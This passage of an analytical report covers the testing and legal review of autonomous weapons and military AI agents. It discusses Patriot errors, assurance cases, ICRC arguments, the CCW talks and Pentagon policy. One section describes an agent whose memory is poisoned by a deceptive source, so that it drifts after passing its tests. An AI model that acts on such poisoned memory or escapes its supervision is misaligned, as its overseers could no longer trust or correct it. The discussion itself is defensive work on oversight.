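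The Tornado's equipment for answering "friend or foe" signals had also failed, probably because it lost power. Ground crew had checked it before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches, but some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. If the crew had known the equipment wasn't working, they could have followed a procedure for flying without it. The inquiry's reviewer recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of failure, an early example of the self-reporting that the Pentagon now lists under trustworthiness.

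After this shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they put Patriot's launchers on standby but kept the system in automatic mode (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and, after the war, led the Army's study of the crews' performance. Days after the change, radar interference produced a false missile track. A battalion officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18.

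Accounts differ on how often Patriot went wrong. Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same rate, 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts three incidents in 12, or 25 per cent. In the third, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery, so 18 per cent is the better figure for Patriot's own shots. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. The error rate was very low per flight but high per shot because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to those conditions.

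Hawley blames over-reliance, which he calls "automation misuse", for much of what happened. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Then Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the Army became complacent. It gave crews less training, staffed them with less experienced people, and taught them to trust the system without question. Hawley says he predicted the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. He thinks the officer recommended for a reprimand over the F/A-18 didn't deserve one, because both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

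Ding thinks this sort of explanation starts too late. He says the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, did not seek operators' feedback until the design was nearly finished. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in training. He also doubts that more experienced crews could have done much with so little time and information. The British inquiry gives some reason to disagree about the Tornado, because it found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may die, so experience would have helped only if it included knowing how often such warnings were false.

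Hawley's position is closer to Ding's than it may appear. He also criticises the way the Pentagon buys systems, and he doesn't believe that putting a person at the controls solves the problem, since people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases instead of rote drills, so that they learn from experience when to trust a system. The Army did add scenarios like those of 2003 to its training, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

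Users can also misunderstand a correct output. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes reported that an approaching aircraft was descending as if to attack, although the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing. They shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, and killed 290 people. Ding notes that the display had no indicator for changes in altitude, so operators had to calculate them from readings taken at different times. By another account, Aegis had reassigned the airliner's track number to a different aircraft without alerting the crew. A better display could have prevented either mistake without making the radar more accurate.

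### An assurance case for the munition

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is fit for a stated use. Its writers start with one overall claim and break it down until each part is specific enough to test. They also look for what the Department of Defense guidebook calls "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

For the example munition, the overall claim might be that it is fit to attack one type of armoured vehicle in open country, in daylight, where the crew has confirmed there is no civilian traffic. The evidence for the first two branches comes from the reliability and countermeasure trials. Evidence for the third could come from 30 planning exercises in which the army gives crews a good reason not to launch, such as a convoy of ambulances built on the same hull as the target vehicle.

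| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Succeeds in at least 88% of flights without countermeasures | 94 successes in 100 trials | The range was easier than the battlefield |
| Robustness | Succeeds in at least 48% of flights against each of the three countermeasures tried | 110 successes in 200 trials against the most effective one | The enemy invents a fourth |
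| Human use | Crews refuse at least 85% of launches outside the approved conditions | Crews refused in 29 of 30 exercises | Crews expected a trick |

Each of the three claims is a lower limit with at least 95 per cent confidence. If each has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three hold could be as low as 85 per cent, even without counting the defeaters. The guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to calculate, and that large cases take a lot of time and money to maintain.

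Human use is the weakest part of the case. Even if none of the 100 reliability trials had ended in a wrong strike, the true rate could be nearly 3 per cent, far above the buyer's limit of one in 1,000. The case therefore depends on crews to keep the munition away from civilians. The evidence that they will comes from 30 classroom exercises, in which they were not under fire and had probably guessed the purpose. The case includes no other safeguard that would correct a bad decision after launch.

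The robustness branch also has a serious gap, since it doesn't cover new countermeasures. But that gap is clear from the wording, so a commander who reads the case can allow for it. The human-use branch is more misleading because its claim sounds as if it applies in war.

The army could strengthen the branch by running unannounced exercises with tired crews and out-of-date traffic reports. It could also reduce what the branch has to support, for example by requiring a drone to check the area immediately before each launch.

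### Approval by task, runtime checks and retesting

The guidebook's methods include task-based certification, which in practice lets a buyer approve a weapon for the tasks it has passed and add others as evidence arrives. For example, the munition's approval might cover open country but exclude woods, where its reliability falls to 85 per cent.

Written limits on how a weapon system may be used can weaken over time. The early guidance against using Patriot's automatic mode lasted until the system did well against missiles. The Army then treated success at that task as a reason to trust the mode more widely. If an approval named the tests that supported it, it would at least be harder to extend that trust without anyone noticing.

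A runtime check is software that monitors conditions while a system operates and forces a safe response if they go outside the tested range. The munition could estimate visibility during its search and, if visibility fell below three kilometres, fly to its preset spot and disarm itself. The check can be a short rule that engineers can verify, even though they can't verify the neural network it supervises.

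Checks also make mistakes. In the reliability trials, the munition succeeded in all 60 flights in clear air and 34 of 40 in haze. Suppose a visibility check stops 90 per cent of hazy flights and mistakenly stops 5 per cent of clear ones. Of 100 launches in the same mix of weather, 57 clear flights and 4 hazy ones would go ahead, with about 60 successes and fewer than one failure. Without the check, there would be 94 successes and 6 failures. The army would have to decide whether avoiding five or six failures, some of which might be wrong strikes, was worth giving up about 34 successes. An enemy could also use smoke to trigger the check.

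Developers can write rules for dangers they have anticipated, such as haze, darkness and uncertain navigation. But a visibility check won't flag an unfamiliar make of tractor on a clear day. For dangers they haven't anticipated, developers need software that detects when an input is unlike the training data, which current models do unreliably.

An assurance case helps testers decide which evidence still applies after an update if it records the version each piece of evidence came from. Retraining the detector would cast doubt on the reliability and robustness branches, while a new map display would affect mainly the human-use branch. The guidebook recommends isolating critical software from the rest so that testers can check a minor change quickly without repeating every test. For the munition, engineers would keep the strike rule and the runtime check separate from the code that formats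 the crew's map.

### Agents in military command

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. Two months later, in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how much confidence current test methods can justify in such systems. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight underlying assumptions about the system being tested, and found that the properties of agents weaken all eight.

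Three of the assumptions are that testers can specify the system's range of behaviour, its inputs, and the other systems it connects to. Another three concern stability, namely that the system's behaviour is repeatable, old evidence still applies, and its objectives don't drift. The last two are that tests of the parts provide some evidence about the whole system, and that people can supervise it.

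Suppose a headquarters tests an agent that summarises reports and remembers past work, and it passes on Monday. By Friday it has stored notes from 500 reports, including some from a deceptive source, and these notes affect which databases it searches next. The agent now differs from the one that passed, but a rule that requires retesting after updates wouldn't apply because nobody has issued an update. The munition's detector doesn't have this problem because its weights are frozen.

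Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them. For agents, they say the weak part is the argument. The headquarters could have a sensible claim and genuine test results but no good reason to think that Monday's results apply on Friday. It might still satisfy every procedural requirement, because these usually require only that the tests took place.

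They conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim such as "the system is safe for command use", but that narrower claims remain possible if the methods for testing them mature. One such claim might be that the agent in the headquarters never sends an order itself, because software blocks any attempt. Another might concern how much its summaries vary when it reads the same reports repeatedly. Testers would have to judge the whole sequence of searches and tool calls as well as the final summary, because a bad search can still lead to a correct summary.

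Some evidence can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding an agent as a decision that commanders keep making. Where nobody can produce evidence, they want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and conditions under which the approval expires. The headquarters might suspend its agent after 30 days, or sooner if the agent gains access to a new database. Similar conditions would suit the munition, whose robustness evidence could expire when enemy soldiers capture an intact one, even if its software hasn't changed.

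The paper reviews methods, so it doesn't measure how far agents' performance in service differs from their test results. It identifies human supervision as a problem but doesn't assess the methods for testing it, because those methods come from research on human performance, which the review didn't cover. It therefore offers little help with the munition's weakest branch. Richard and colleagues add that testers need a defined baseline of an agent's performance to judge whether operators rely on it appropriately, and that this baseline is hard to establish while the agent keeps changing.

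## What law and military policy require

None of the main treaties and policies sets a minimum success rate for an autonomous weapon, apart from limits on the share of certain mines that may stay live. Most require tests, legal reviews and human judgement, and leave the checking to the government that wants the weapon.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article mentions neither reliability nor robustness, but reviewers need evidence of both. Unless they know how often a munition attacks civilian vehicles such as tractors by mistake, they can't judge whether a crew could use it lawfully.

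Each state conducts the legal review of its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to have a standing review procedure. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires these reviews, but its own policy also requires them.

According to the ICRC's position paper, reviewers must be able to anticipate how a weapon will operate in its normal or expected circumstances. A state must also review the weapon again after any modification that alters its function, including when machine learning changes how it selects targets. If developers retrained the munition's detector every month, the state's lawyers might have to conduct twelve reviews a year, each needing new test results.

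Enemy countermeasures are an expected circumstance in war, so the reviewers should see the trials against jamming, decoys and camouflage as well as the 94 per cent figure. They should worry more about jamming than about camouflage, because jamming caused more wrong strikes, and a flight that finds nothing wastes a munition but breaks no law.

### When a weapon is indiscriminate by nature

The ICRC goes further and argues that poor performance can make an autonomous weapon unlawful everywhere. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

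- IHL prohibits any weapon that users can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires.
- An autonomous weapon selects its own target, so whether users can direct it depends on how reliably it selects, how accurately it strikes and how predictable its effects are.
- If users can't understand, predict or explain the weapon's output, launching it is "tantamount to blind firing".
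- A weapon that works in this way is therefore indiscriminate by nature, and no army may use it.

The ICRC thinks this conclusion probably covers complex swarms and weapons that keep learning after launch.

The second premise is the weakest, because the ICRC gives no failure rate at which users stop being able to direct a weapon. The ICRC itself has said that reliability is a matter of degree, but a weapon is either lawful or unlawful. A munition that struck the wrong object on half its flights would surely be unlawful, and one that did so once in a million flights would not, but the answer is much less clear at 1 per cent or 6 per cent. Two reviewers could read the same trial report and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the ICRC.

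Courts haven't set the number either. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces had fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb. The judges found the rocket incapable of hitting specific targets because it was unguided, scattered widely and had been fired from the limit of its range, where it could land about a kilometre off. Their finding was about that weapon's accuracy at that range, so it gives no general threshold and doesn't address failures in selecting a target.

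There are good reasons not to set a maximum error rate. The harm from errors depends on where a weapon is used, so a bad detector over an empty desert may do less harm than a good one over a market town. An army might also treat a legal limit of 1 per cent as permission to strike the wrong object once in every 100 flights.

Yet states have agreed on failure rates before. Under the 1996 version of the CCW's protocol on mines, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Testers can confirm the second limit at 95 per cent confidence if they test 2,995 mines and none still works after 120 days. The ICRC cites it as one precedent for regulating autonomous weapons, but notes that most states soon found the protocol's approach inadequate for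 anti-personnel mines and banned them.

A similar limit would be harder to write for a detector, because a treaty would have to specify the mix of tractors, lorries and other objects along with the rate.

If the third premise requires a lawful weapon's output to be fully explainable, every weapon with a learned detector is unlawful, because nobody can fully explain why a neural network gives a particular tractor a high score. The ICRC seems to want less than that, because elsewhere it asks only that users can predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". But it also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples of unpredictable weapons, without excluding those whose weights are frozen. The munition's detector doesn't change after launch, and a crew that had surveyed the ground might predict its effects fairly well.

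The ICRC could reply that a good test record is evidence only about conditions like those tested, and that nobody can tell which conditions are alike without an explanation of the software's behavior. KataGo's three years of excellent results before the ring attack support that reply. But they don't show that opaque software is always unpredictable, and a blanket prohibition would need evidence that comes closer to showing this.

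### What a commander must know before launch

A crew can also use a lawful weapon unlawfully. The ICRC interprets each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and time in which it is active. Launching such a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

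The ICRC also discusses robustness, though not by name. It says the commander has to consider the risk of tampering, including adversarial attacks, and how the weapon will react to spoofing and other countermeasures. The ICRC compares this with choosing a guided bomb. An officer needs to know whether the bomb uses satellite signals, which an enemy can fake, or a laser, which smoke can block. Similarly, a commander in a heavily jammed sector would need to know that the munition struck outside its rectangle in 6 per cent of the jamming trials.

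The ICRC requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. Taken literally, this standard is impossible to meet near civilians, because no weapon has a zero chance of error. However, the ICRC limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable changes and asks that users be "reasonably satisfied". These limits imply that some small risk is acceptable, but the ICRC doesn't specify how much.

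The rule on precautions is easier to apply because it is comparative. An attacker must take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians, which may mean choosing a different weapon. Suppose that under jamming, the army's guided missile strikes the wrong object in one flight out of 200 and the munition does so in 12 out of 200. If the missile is available and can do the job, the crew has a strong legal reason to use it, regardless of where the limit of acceptable risk lies.

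The treaty the ICRC wants would mostly avoid the question of a failure rate by limiting the damage errors can do. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The treaty would also limit how long, how widely and how many times a weapon could strike, and keep it away from civilians. It would require human supervision or, where that isn't feasible, a mechanism that disarms or destroys the weapon.

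The example munition would satisfy some of these rules because it targets armoured vehicles, has one warhead and disarms itself after thirty minutes. But the crew could launch it only where there were no civilians, which rules out most farmland unless people have left. Its makers might also have to add a way for the crew to intervene, if feasible. The rule on targets would not protect an ambulance built on a tank's hull.

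### The talks in Geneva

Governments have nearly agreed that autonomous weapons must be reliable, but without specifying a numerical threshold. The CCW group of experts revised the wording several times in 2026. In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group, in *Box IV* (2026), to restore references to reliability and predictability and to remove a phrase that presented the section's measures as additions to states' legal obligations.

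The July draft, whose reliability requirement the ICRC urged states to keep, also required predictability, traceability and explainability. Robustness wasn't on the list.

The four words were cut in the final week. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a revised draft from 3 September, one day before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript of a later meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, and adds that the final version also lost its references to design and development. The United States wanted flexibility, including over how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

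The group's chair told the same later meeting that the remaining measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is close to predictability, but it doesn't replace reliability, because a munition that strikes the wrong vehicle on every tenth flight is unreliable even if the army using it understands that it does so.

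The deletion changes nobody's duties for now, because the text isn't binding and "adequately reliable" would have left each government to decide what was adequate. It may matter later, since the text is the natural starting point for further talks. The forum works by consensus, so states that want the word back will have to persuade the governments that opposed it.

The example munition would fall under the group's description of an autonomous weapon. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The description covers a weapon that chooses freely within a class, but apparently not one that chooses only among six vehicles its crew has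 already identified, although its tracker could still switch from one of them to a passing lorry.

Each state is still responsible for its own checks. The report calls for legal reviews, but Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that each state will conduct them according to its own obligations. Türkiye also said that the word "must" in the text creates no new duties.

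The treaty's members agreed in November to a two-year process, during which the experts will also recommend whether the new instrument should be a binding protocol. Anews reported that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. Consensus requires Russia's agreement, and Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

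### The Pentagon's directive

The most detailed US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires officials who approve a weapon to consider its reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and must function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures.

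The directive sets no numerical standard for reliability or robustness. It calls for evidence in proportion to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon for use near a town should need more evidence than one for use on the open sea, but the directive doesn't specify how much more.

For weapons that use AI, testing has to show that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". The requirements give "robust" a testable meaning, but whoever writes them decides what that meaning is. Of the two detectors tested in thickening haze, only detector A would meet a requirement to find 80 per cent of vehicles at 4 kilometres' visibility. If the requirement applied at 6 kilometres instead, detector B would also count as robust, although it misses most vehicles at 2 kilometres' visibility.

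The same applies to hostile changes, since officials can choose which countermeasures the design requirements list. They may also be tempted to relax a requirement that an expensive programme keeps missing. The demand that weapons work against adaptive adversaries partly offsets this, because it lets testers look beyond the list and insist on an open search for the most harmful countermeasure. A lenient tester could still treat the design requirements as enough.

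The directive also requires continued confidence that weapons will avoid unintended engagements and "resist interference by unauthorized parties". The second phrase fits a hacker who takes control of a munition better than a tank crew that paints its vehicle to deceive one. A programme office that relied on this phrase alone could concentrate on cybersecurity and leave out deception.

Three senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from it. That exemption would probably cover a system like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's testing rules.

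The Pentagon's operational test office judges whether the weapons it oversees have been tested rigorously enough. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant work. The armed services still run most of the trials themselves, but the cut left fewer people outside the services to question a weak design requirement or a test range that was too easy.

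### The overdue update

The directive may already be out of date. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a version of a Bloomberg report published by the Argentine outlet Formosa Deportiva.

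No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so nobody outside the government can say whether the testing rules have changed. The Pentagon was reorganising at the same time, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described new deadlines for a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

The lack of a public text doesn't prove that the Pentagon missed its deadline. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change, which became public only when Bloomberg obtained the document. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another version of that report, quotes the doctrine as saying that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious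 moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, but the law doesn't require it to tell the public.

There is also disagreement about how much needs changing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Definitions also affect testing. If a new definition moved the example munition into the semi-autonomous category, it could become exempt from the senior review even if its failure rate stayed the same.

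### What "reliable" covers in military principles

The Pentagon, NATO and the British Ministry of Defence have each published principles for military AI, including one headed "reliable" or "reliability". The first three rows of the table below describe those principles. The last row covers the testing commitment in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US-led statement from 2023 that more than 50 governments have endorsed.

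| Text | Robustness named? | Security named? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (2020) | No, "effectiveness" instead | Yes | The Pentagon |
| NATO (2021) | Yes | Yes | NATO or national certifiers |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Yes | Yes | The Ministry of Defence |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No, "effectiveness" instead | Yes | Each state, for itself |

In 2019 the Pentagon's advisory Defense Innovation Board proposed principles that included testing the "safety, security, and robustness" of AI systems. The Pentagon adopted the principles four months later with "effectiveness" in place of "robustness". NATO then used the board's wording, with "robustness", while the Political Declaration used the Pentagon's, with "effectiveness".

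An effectiveness test can be an average over expected conditions, and the munition would do well on such a test with 94 per cent, even if an enemy could easily fool it. The change may have seemed minor because a weapon that is easily fooled isn't very effective in war.

The British principle requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Its explanation defines reliability as meeting design criteria and performing as expected within acceptable limits, which officials must review regularly, especially when a system learns or moves to a new setting. On security, it mentions cybersecurity, data protection and privacy, but it barely covers attacks in which an enemy changes what a camera records without tampering with the computer.

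Allies who buy the same munition could therefore each call it reliable based on different evidence. An American official could do so after trials of safety, security and effectiveness, while a NATO certifier would also need some test of robustness. None of the principles sets a required level for any property. The American and NATO versions also limit testing to a system's defined uses, which raises the same problem as design requirements. KataGo's defined use was playing Go by the rules, and the attackers beat it while following those rules.

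The Political Declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspectors. It says states should check that systems that keep learning haven't lost critical safety features, and should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The three principles headed "reliable" don't state either measure explicitly. The crew of the example munition couldn't disengage or deactivate it after launch.

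### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in public about whether AI was reliable enough for weapons. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified military work on condition that the Pentagon didn't use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He didn't oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might be critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon hadn't accepted. He added that the weapons would need oversight and safeguards that didn't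 yet exist.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no wish to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it wouldn't let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The Pentagon didn't reply that the models were reliable, so the two sides were arguing less about Claude's failure rate than about who decides when that rate is low enough.

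On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the company's challenge. Neither court decided whether the models were reliable enough for weapons.

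Amodei's claim is plausible, but he gave no test result, task or threshold to support it. The nearest evidence comes from the retail, hotel and insurance office tasks described earlier, where Claude Opus 5, a later model, succeeded in all 20 runs on fewer than half the tasks. That is a poor record for actions that can't be undone, but it is weak evidence about a weapon in which a specialised detector picks the target and a language model only plans the route.

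OpenAI, a rival company, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that same week. The contract terms it published allow all lawful uses but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. They also cite the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as requiring rigorous testing in realistic environments. OpenAI said the contract would hold the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if the Pentagon later changed them.

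The clause on human control may restrict little, because the directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. The reference to testing requires more, but the Pentagon also writes the design requirements that weapons are tested against.
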